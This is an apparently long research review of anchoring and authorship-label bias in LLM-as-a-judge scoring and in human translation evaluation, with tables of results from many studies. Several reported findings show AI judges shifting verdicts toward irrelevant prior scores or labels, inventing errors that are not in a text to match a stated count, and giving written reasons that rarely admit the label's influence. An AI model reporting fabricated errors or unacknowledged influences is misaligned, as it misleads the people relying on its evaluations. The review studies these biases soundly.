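An index of 0 means that changing the number made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. For the wheel, it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. The index compares responses to two different numbers, whereas the cue effect compares a prompt that has a number with one that doesn't. An evaluator that deducts a point whenever the prompt includes a previous score, whatever that score is, would have a cue effect of −1 and an anchoring index of 0.

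### An old score on a revised text

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on old scores in a judge's prompt. The researchers, who work at the messaging company Infobip, had in mind a common kind of pipeline in which a model writes a text and a judge scores it from 0 to 5. Any text that scores below 4.0 goes back for revision, and the judge then scores the new version, often with the old score still in the prompt.

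The researchers gave each judge the same text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rubric. In the second, it also had a note that the text was a revision. In the third, the note gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. The prior score was therefore unrelated to the text's quality, but the prompt did not disclose this.

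GPT-5.2 wrote the 20 texts, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked it for "competent but not exceptional" work and screened the results by hand. Eight models scored every text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a valid score.

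The table compares the third condition with the first. The last column shows how the share of scores at or above 4.0 changed, in percentage points.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
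| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt contained the old score. The intervals reflect how much the effect varied between texts, and Claude's is wide because it marked some texts down far more than others. The 100 repetitions make the averages for these 20 texts precise, but the results may still not apply to other texts.

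A small drop in score can cause many texts near the threshold to be rejected. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by almost 6 percentage points. In a real pipeline, a rejected text would return with another low score attached, which could lower its next score further.

Choosing a bigger or newer model doesn't look like a reliable way to avoid anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found anchoring in most models on estimation tasks, but less in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The judges in the table don't consistently follow that pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shifted most, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came third. Among the Llama models, the 3B version shifted clearly and the 8B version didn't shift at all.

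Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't fully explain the falls. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose score without the note was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

The effect also depended on the task. Averaged over the judges, the score fell by 0.338 for factual answers, 0.322 for summaries and 0.282 for creative writing, but by only 0.047 for code review. The rubric doesn't explain the smaller drop for code review, because summarization used the same one. Perhaps flaws in code are easier to verify, though factual answers can also be checked and their scores fell most. None of the tasks was translation. Summarization is probably the closest, since the judge has to compare a text with its source, but five summaries are too few to reliably predict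 the effect on translation scores.

### Does the number matter, or only the note?

The third condition adds an attempt number and the words "prior score" along with the score itself, so comparing it with the second doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore took one creative-writing text whose GPT-4.1 score had changed a lot between conditions. They set the prior score to 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 and ran each version 100 times at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 gave the text 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with a note calling it a revision, and an average of 4.358 with a prior score.

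They also recorded the model's token probabilities. A language model writes its output one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Without a prior score in the prompt, when GPT-4.1 was about to write its score, the digit 5 had a probability of 92.6% and the digit 4 had 7.4%. With a prior score, the 4 had practically 100%, and it made almost no difference whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9.

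The wheel of fortune produced a different pattern, in which a higher number led to a higher estimate. GPT-4.1 may have responded to the information that an earlier version had failed, since any prior score below 4.0 conveys that. But the probabilities cover only the digit before the decimal point, which is the same for scores of 4.1 and 4.8, so the prior score could have influenced the decimals without changing the probabilities.

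On the creative text, the presence of the note mattered more than the number in it, but on a summary about relativity the number mattered a great deal. GPT-4.1's score for the summary rose by 0.267 for every extra point in the prior score. If the relation is linear, the reported averages imply a score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and about 4.2 after 3.9. Without any note, the summary got 4.245. A prior score of 3.9 therefore barely lowered the result, while one of 1.0 lowered it enough that the summary was no longer accepted.

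The token probe on other models doesn't settle the question. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weak version of the first pattern, and the two larger Llama models had no clear shift to explain. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that a proper test would need a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. For a translation evaluator, that could be a job number of the same length as the previous score.

### Wrong labels on real messages

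Infobip also has a system that checks whether customers' campaign messages comply with the rules. People had labelled 441 of these messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had got 222 wrong and 219 right. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reclassify the messages.

For the 222 errors, they put the classifier's wrong label into the prompt as the earlier result. GPT-4.1 corrected 11.26% of the errors with this label in the prompt, compared with 21.62% with no earlier label and 22.97% when told only that this was a second look. The wrong label therefore prevented almost half of the corrections the model would otherwise have made.

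For each of the 219 messages the classifier had got right, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier result. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. It switched to the wrong label in the prompt for 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label.

These judgments have a known right answer, so the shifts are plainly errors, which nobody could establish for the 0–5 scores. But every label in the experiment was wrong. The researchers didn't show GPT-4.1 the classifier's correct labels, which might have helped it, and so the results don't say whether an earlier label does more harm than good overall. (Whether it is a mistake to use an informative prior score at all depends on what the score is for, as with a client's satisfaction.)

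GPT-4.1 was also bad at this task. From the reported percentages, it classified about 215 of the 441 messages correctly without seeing a label, roughly as many as the classifier it was supposed to check. Low confidence may make a judge more likely to rely on a label. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which low-confidence models remained susceptible to anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confident models could resist anchors even when wrong.

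*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an extreme version of this contrast for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The model's median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions, but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, which it couldn't know. The paper adds that following the only number available may be rational in that case. A translation evaluator falls between these cases, since it can be sure about a wrong weekday but not about a slightly stiff phrase.

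### Reasoning and warnings as remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One told the judge to analyse the text step by step, criterion by criterion, before scoring. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They tested both with GPT-4.1 on the relativity summary and the compliance messages. In the table, the accuracy figures are for the 219 messages that the old classifier had labelled correctly, and the last column shows the share of initially correct judgments that changed to the wrong label.

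| Prompt | Summary, no prior score | Summary, prior score | Accuracy, no label | Accuracy, wrong label | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | 76.26% | 68.49% | 10.18% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | 68.04% | 62.56% | 13.42% |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | 74.43% | 74.43% | 4.29% |

On the summary, neither reasoning nor the warning reduced the cue effect, which was −0.429 with the standard prompt, −0.633 with reasoning and −0.457 with the warning. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the presence of a prior score still lowered the new score by almost half a point. Reasoning made the size matter more, and the new score rose by 0.506 for each additional point in the prior score.

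When the prompt included a prior score, adding the warning raised the judge's score for the summary from 3.817 to 4.043, closer to the original 4.245. But the warning also raised the score when the prompt included no prior score. Anyone testing such a remedy has to compare scores from the same prompt with and without the cue, or they will mistake a generally more lenient judge for an independent one.

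The warning worked better on the compliance messages. Accuracy was the same with and without the wrong label, and the improvement over the standard prompt was larger than chance would easily explain. But the warning didn't fully protect against the wrong label. Of the messages that the old classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 29.73% without a label and 22.52% with the wrong one. Reasoning raised the correction rate without a label to 36.94%, but with the wrong label the rate was again 22.52%.

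The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell why the warning had mixed results. Translation scoring could resemble either task, because an MQM evaluator makes categorical decisions about severity that are then converted into a number. One summary and one set of messages, both judged by a single model, are too little evidence to recommend a warning for translation. Leaving the old score out of the prompt avoids the problem and saves the extra tokens that the warning (6.2%) and the reasoning (17.7%) add.

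### High scores and stated expectations

All the prior scores in the Infobip experiment were below the acceptance threshold, so it can't show whether a high score would raise the judge's own. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 papers in the health professions on a scale from 1 to 4, and put each possible score in the prompt in turn. They attributed the score to a specialised model that had screened the paper, and told the reviewer to depart from it only on substantial evidence.

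In the main test, with Llama-3.1-8B, the reviewer's score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases. This is only about seven percentage points above the 25% expected from a reviewer that ignored the supplied scores, since each paper appeared with all four. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, which is modest given that the model was explicitly instructed to use the supplied score. Llama-3.1-8B was also the model that hardly reacted to prior scores in the Infobip experiment.

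When the prompt included the human experts' score, the model corrected 31 of the 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of the 82 that had been too high, or 46% in each case. A higher supplied score therefore seems to shift the model's score about as often as a lower one. But the model also changed 51 correct scores to wrong ones, even though the prompt contained the correct score, so much of the change was probably random. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, used the supplied score far more effectively, and its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 84.4%.

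The written reviews also changed. They usually contained more praise and less criticism when a supplied score led Llama-3.1-8B to raise its own score, and usually discussed novelty less when it led the model to lower its score. A reader who checks will therefore find that the explanation supports the model's score, whether the supplied score raised or lowered it.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered estimation questions that mentioned a threshold, with a donation at stake. Its answers to one question about crochet were usually much higher with a high threshold (80th percentile) than with a low one (20th percentile). These were estimates of quantities, not quality scores, but they suggest that high anchors still influence newer models.

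*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing how a stated expectation affects an evaluator that lists errors. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. In some prompts, the models were given no number, while in others they were told that the passage contained "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was two more or two fewer than the annotator's count. The table shows how many errors the models reported on average, relative to that count.

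| Model | No number given | Told two too many | Told two too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.24 | +2.00 | −1.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.27 | +2.00 | −1.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.16 | +1.98 | −1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.86 | +1.85 | −1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.15 | −2.40 | −2.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.75 | −2.89 | −3.03 |

The two error counts stated in the prompts were four apart. The counts reported by the GPT and Claude models shifted by 82% to 94% of that difference (an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94). The index for the Gemini models was about 0.05 or less, but they reported too few errors regardless of the number in the prompt. Their stability may therefore reflect a tendency to list few errors more than independence from the stated number.

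In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt didn't give a number of errors. When told that there were six, it listed "theirselves" again and added five errors that weren't in the text, including four spaces before punctuation marks. Giving the models the true number made their error counts far more accurate on the 83 passages for which they also wrote out corrections, but the corrections matched the human ones only slightly better.

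GPT-5.4's results illustrate how an anchor pulls estimates towards its own value, not simply up or down. Without an anchor, the model reported about seven errors too many, so even an inflated number in the prompt made it report fewer. In an MQM evaluation, telling this model to expect a bad translation could therefore have raised the score.

### "This vendor usually scores 95"

A note like this probably has a weaker effect than the prompts in these experiments. Yang's prompts stated how many errors the passage contained and included an instruction to find that many, so a model could match the number just by following instructions. A vendor's average describes other translations and comes with no such instruction.

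Scores attached to other texts can still affect a judge's ratings. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a reference answer with a score between 1 and 5 to the judge's prompt. When the reference score was 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the answer they were rating a similar score. A reference with a score of 5 didn't have the same effect, and it brought the judges' scores closest to human ratings. But the researchers used a different reference answer for each score, so the judges may have reacted to the text as much as to the number.

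In Lail and Markham (2026), *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, a scored example slightly improved accuracy. GPT-5.4 picked the best of four answers in 71.7% of cases without an example, 72.4% with a good one and 73.8% with a bad one. But the same example accompanied all four answers, so a shift that affected them equally would have left the ranking unchanged. A note about one vendor accompanies only that vendor's translations, so any shift it causes affects an agency's comparison between vendors.

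Whether the note would raise or lower a score depends partly on what the evaluator would have given without it. On WMT's 100-point scale, 95 is the score for exactly two minor errors. An evaluator that treats 95 as a target might overlook some errors in a poor translation and look for two minor ones in a flawless translation. If the evaluator only gives a number, the note might change very little, because 95 was already GPT-4's usual score in Kocmi and Federmann's experiment. A note such as "This vendor usually scores 60" would be more likely to have a visible effect.

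Evaluators may also react to the same note in opposite ways. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models rate answers to factual questions with and without the opinions of six named people in the prompt. The opinions shifted ratings of the same answers in different directions depending on the model. A vendor's good reputation could lead one evaluator to excuse a clumsy sentence and another to mark it down for falling short of the vendor's usual standard.

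## People judging translations labelled human or machine

LLM judges learned much of what they know about good and bad writing from people, so it helps to know how people react to authorship labels. Asscher and Glikson (2023), in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, tested this with 284 people online. The translation served an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful. All participants judged the same translation, but some believed it was by a machine and others believed it was by a human translator.

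Participants who believed the translation was done by a machine rated it as less accurate and reliable. They also thought it conveyed the worker's cultural and emotional otherness less well and would help the worker less. Both translators and non-translators showed this bias. If about half of the participants saw each label, a difference had to be at least roughly a quarter of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the effects were probably not tiny.

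The lower accuracy ratings are the clearest sign of bias, because accuracy depends only on the source and the translation. How much a translation helps the worker also depends on the listener, who may well take a human translator more seriously. A participant who can't read one of the languages has some reason to treat the label, like a client's satisfaction, as evidence.

The label affected more than the ratings. Participants who gave the machine's version lower ratings wanted more strongly to change the worker's original message, so someone who distrusts the software may end up saying something different.

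### Labels on other kinds of text

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how much labels shift people's choices between two texts. They took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions in the same styles. Then 556 people chose which version matched the style better. Without labels, they chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Correct labels lowered this to 47.8%, and swapped labels, which credited GPT-4's text to Queneau, raised it to 61.5%.

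The total shift of 13.7 percentage points may partly reflect Queneau's fame, since the labels named him. Haverals and Martin also tested plainer labels, but only on language models. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people likewise preferred texts labelled "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for naming an AI as the author. Each of their 254 participants read one of two very short stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, an AI's name or no name above it. On a 7-point scale, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI's and 4.37 with none. The gap between the human and AI names is about a seventh of a standard deviation, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

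The label did change how much work people thought went into the story. Their typical estimate was that it took the human 148 minutes to write and the AI 6 minutes. People with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend the story when it was labelled as AI-written, but people with a high opinion of AI were not.

Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. Haverals and Martin's participants saw two texts with opposite labels and had to pick one, so a slight bias could decide a close choice. Todasco and Cesare's participants rated a single story for pleasure. Asscher and Glikson's participants had more reason to worry about a machine, because a mistranslation could harm the immigrant worker.

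### Why researchers hide the origin

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people who saw no labels preferred GPT-4's versions by a small but statistically significant margin. That preference disappeared among people who saw correct labels. Telling raters which translations are human and which are machine could therefore, on its own, change the conclusion of a study comparing the two. This risk also applies to ordinary translation research, since WMT's data includes human translations.

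Raters who aren't told whether a translation is human or machine can still make a guess, which may be wrong. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare human and machine translations of long excerpts from recent novels in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*. After reading both versions, the readers correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 comparisons. In 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine translation.

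The readers made this final guess after stating their preference, so they may have guessed that the translation they preferred was the human one. If their suspicions did influence their preferences, the bias was limited, because guesses this close to chance can't have favoured human or machine translation much.

Hiding a translation's origin works less well when raters recognise machine output. In *Does the perceived source of a translation* (2025), student translators working from Chinese into English were reasonably good at telling human translations from machine ones, especially in literary texts. The quality of their revisions depended partly on whether they thought a human or a machine had produced the translation.

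### When raters see a reference translation

In some evaluations, raters compare the machine's output with a human reference translation instead of the source, so that people who know only the target language can do the job. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, asked whether the choice of reference changes the scores. They had four groups of five people rate the same 100 machine translations from Chinese, such as "But all this is beyond the control of you," on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave each group a different set of professional references.

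| Reference that the group saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |

Across all 100 sentences, the groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Raters given the same reference agreed with each other slightly more than raters given different ones (0.197 against 0.163 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters. They picked the sentences whose similarity to the four references varied most, so the effect on ordinary sentences is probably smaller.

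A year later, in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) found errors in how the original analysis had calculated its confidence intervals. Once corrected, the intervals for the two kappa values overlapped. They also argued that the gap of 0.76 between the groups' averages proves little, because individual raters who shared a reference had averages that differed by as much as 0.97.

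That second argument is weaker than it looks, because an average over five people should vary much less than one person's average. The ranges that Ma and colleagues report for each group suggest that four groups of five would typically differ by only about 0.3 by chance. The references therefore probably did make some groups stricter than others, although the 0.3 figure is a rough estimate from 20 people.

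Ma and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which crowd workers scored machine translations twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against a professional's corrected version of the machine's output. The corrected version differs from the output only where the output was wrong, so a good translation can't lose marks for using different words. At least 15 people scored each translation in each condition. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for 100 Chinese–English translations and 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones.

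Only two translations clearly broke the pattern. One had a mistake in its reference. In the other, the machine had translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference had *sincero* (sincere).

The papers disagree about whether a reference can bias raters for or against particular translations. Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they collected more ratings per translation and made a fairer comparison. But a correlation stays the same if a reference lowers every score by the same amount, so they couldn't rule out that some references make raters stricter overall. This matters little when all systems share the same references, but it makes scores from different evaluations hard to compare.

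### When raters see someone else's error marks

An earlier annotator's error marks can anchor a rater just as a previous score can, but they also show the rater specific places in the text to check. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators at Google revised existing MQM annotations of news translations without knowing whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a program's. The table shows what they did with the marks on English–German translations, as percentages of the number of existing marks.

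| Origin of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 83.4 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 41.0 |
| Another translator | 67.3 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 54.6 |
| Software | 47.5 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 202.1 |

The translators kept fewer marks when the marks came from someone else, so they weren't just approving what they saw. To test for undue trust, Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to words that none of three earlier annotators had marked. The translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. One translator kept 78.8%. WMT's rules deduct 5 points for a major error, so each false mark lowered the English–German scores by more than a point on average.

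Riley and colleagues also found benefits. Agreement between raters is usually poor evidence here, since two people who copy the same wrong marks will agree perfectly, so the researchers compared annotations from entirely separate people. For English–German, agreement on which of two translations was better rose from about 0.57 to about 0.65 when both sets of annotations had been revised. Seeing the software's marks also generally brought raters' annotations closer to those of colleagues who had never seen the marks, which would be hard to explain if the marks had only misled raters.

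In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators scored English–German translations under ESA, with error marks from GPT-4 already in place. Their final annotations had 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 for annotators without the marks, and their average score was 76.7 instead of 81.8. It is harder here to tell whether the marks helped the translators find errors or influenced their judgement.

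Many of the extra errors may have been real. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), better-qualified annotators found 3.34 errors per segment where WMT's annotators had found 0.65, although both groups followed ESA and worked without assistance. Zouhar and colleagues also found that assisted scores correlated better with independent MQM annotations than unassisted scores did.

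Zouhar and colleagues tested the annotators' attention by damaging some translations and leaving the damage unmarked. Annotators with AI marks found the damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those without. But they scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without marks. The marks also seem to have passed on some of the software's preferences, since both the assisted annotators and the GPT-4 evaluator ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method may favour systems built on the same model as the assistant.

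Popov and colleagues tried something similar with reports from their three-model evaluator. One group of experts first annotated 600 English–Russian segments alone, then revised their annotations after reading the reports. A second group had the reports from the start.

| Annotations | Errors per segment | Accuracy score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, working alone | 5.60 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
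| First group, after reading the reports | 7.04 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Second group, with the reports from the start | 6.00 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| The reports themselves | 8.09 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

The first group's accuracy scores moved about a quarter of the way towards the much harsher scores in the reports. This looks like anchoring, though the experts also had a second chance to look for errors, and their error count rose by 26%. When the translators in Riley and colleagues' study revised their own marks without seeing anyone else's opinion, their counts rose by about 19% in Chinese–English and 31% in English–German. So a second look alone could explain the whole 26% increase. The second group looked only once and marked just 7% more errors than the first group had on its own.

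Popov and colleagues call the study preliminary, and they did not check whether the added error marks were correct. To tell whether the report helped the experts or unduly influenced them, researchers would need another group that revises its work without a report, and a blind check of the new marks. Planted errors would also help, because an expert who keeps one has certainly made a mistake.

### What a language model might inherit

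None of these experiments traced a model's behaviour back to its training data, so any claim about what an LLM inherits from human judgments is an inference. A metric can't learn to mark down translations labelled "machine" from the scores of raters who didn't know who made them, but it can still learn those raters' other weaknesses.

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 306 people rate easy-to-read translations and versions that kept more of the source's content. Participants rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but not reliably for difficult literary and philosophical prose, even though they could see the source. A metric trained on such ratings might undervalue faithfulness in the texts where it is hardest to check.

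General-purpose LLMs are also trained on what people write about translation, including decades of complaints about translation software. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn a bias against AI writing from such cultural material and from the human preferences that developers use to train them. If this is right, a machine label should lower the score an LLM gives a translation, as it lowered the scores given by Asscher and Glikson's participants. The effect would probably be larger when the model judges tone and style than when it judges an error such as a wrong date, which it can check against the source.

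When most machine translation was clumsy, the word "machine" predicted errors. A model trained on texts from that time could still associate the word with errors after the software improved. Collecting new ratings blind would not remove this association, because it comes from the training texts rather than the ratings.

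## LLM judges told who wrote the text

Like people, language models favour writing labelled as human, at least when judging literary style. Haverals and Martin had 13 models make the same choices as people between Queneau's passages and GPT-4's. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The difference between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 in people. The pattern was similar when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't be the main explanation.

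Four other experiments, none of which tested translation scoring, changed what an LLM judge's prompt said about the author while keeping the text the same. The effects range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 70, partly because the experiments gave the judges very different tasks.

### Agreeing with an opinion

The largest of the four studies, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), appeared in *Science Advances* in November 2025. Germani and Spitale asked OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large for "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800.

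The same four models then rated every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from the US, France or China, to an unspecified LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

The rating ran from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), so it measured how much the judge agreed with the opinion in the text, not the quality of the writing. A judge that disagreed with the conclusion of an excellent paragraph could give it a 0.

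When no source was named, average ratings were above 0.9 for every combination of writer and judge, so the models mostly agreed with each other's statements. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek gave Grok's statements an average of only 0.56.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings of all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest average drop, 0.06 across all topics. On politics and international relations, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 0.24, Grok's by 0.14, Mistral's by 0.05 and o3-mini's by 0.03, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

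Some ratings changed completely with the stated author. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was described as "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0 was that a Chinese person should be expected to uphold the One-China principle. Grok gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 0.95 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the idea did not fit the American system.

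Germani and Spitale infer that the models judged each statement against the view they expected from such an author. They also suggest that developers' training on politically sensitive topics may have produced the behaviour. On either account, the models were partly rating whether the opinion suited the person, which they had not been asked to do. There is less reason to expect this mistake in translation scoring, because a translator isn't stating their own opinion.

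Human and machine labels had a tiny effect by comparison. Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered Mistral's average rating by 0.0085, DeepSeek's by 0.0053 and Grok's by 0.0034, compared with giving no source. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered these models' ratings slightly. With o3-mini, both labels raised the rating, by 0.0067 for a person and 0.0060 for an LLM. In *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news item about the study, Spitale describes "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is strong wording for a gap below one hundredth of the scale. Ratings above 0.9 had plenty of room to fall, so the scale's upper limit can't explain why the penalties were so small.

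### Model names on blog posts

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing judgments of quality. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then judged the 30 posts without the authors' names, with the real names, and with two sets of false names. They picked the best post for each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

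The table shows how often each model picked its own posts as the best. The posts were the same in every column. (The 25.8% follows from the reported drop of 24.2 points.)

| Judge | No names | Real names | A false name on its own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as Claude) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as Gemini) |

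The name "Claude" generally helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Saraf and colleagues report swings of up to 50 percentage points in these choices. The cue effect compares results with and without names, and by that measure the largest drop in the table is 34 points, for posts that Gemini wrote and that were labelled "Gemini".

The ratings changed by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale. Names affected ratings for informativeness the most and hardly changed those for conciseness, perhaps because a judge can see directly whether a short post wastes words.

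It makes sense that choices moved more than ratings, because a small change in ratings can change which post comes first. If three posts deserve 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, a name that adds 0.3 to the first post's rating moves it from last to first. All three posts also had names, so a post could lose because the name on a rival post helped that post. When the posts had their real names, ChatGPT picked its own slightly less often but picked Claude's 11 points more often, so its own name may have done no harm.

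Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and give no confidence intervals. Their design also can't show why the names mattered. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, argue that using real model names makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's reputation from how the judge treats its own work. They found that anonymous labels for "own" and "other" were enough to shift scores.

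### Expert, human, LLM or unknown

Two papers from overlapping teams described the text's author in general terms instead of by brand name. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label.

Both papers used 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. The judge picked the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. After the two texts, the prompt stated who had supposedly written each, for example a human author for the first and an LLM for the second. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the pair again.

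The verdict shift rate is meant to be the share of verdicts that change when the labels trade places. The figures in both papers' tables are actually a difference between two selection rates:

$$\text{VSR} = P(\text{first text chosen} \mid \text{labels } A, B) - P(\text{first text chosen} \mid \text{labels } B, A)$$

GPT-4o chose the first story in 78% of pairs when that story was labelled "human" and the second "LLM", and in 62% when the labels were swapped. The verdict shift rate is 16 points, and the positive sign means that the "human" label made GPT-4o more likely to choose a story.

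This figure can be lower than the share of verdicts that changed. If 20 of 100 verdicts move towards the human label and 5 move towards the LLM label, 25 have changed, but the figure is 15 points. The figure is therefore a minimum for the share of verdicts affected and a good measure of the label's overall direction.

The next table gives the results for the short stories. Each "mentioned" column shows the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the judge's written reasons that explicitly refer to the label.

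| Judge | "Human" over "LLM" | Mentioned | "Educated" over "uneducated" | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

All six judges preferred stories labelled as human-written. On the Reddit answers, the shift was only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Labels stating the author's gender had small effects with no consistent direction, so the judges didn't react to just any remark about the author.

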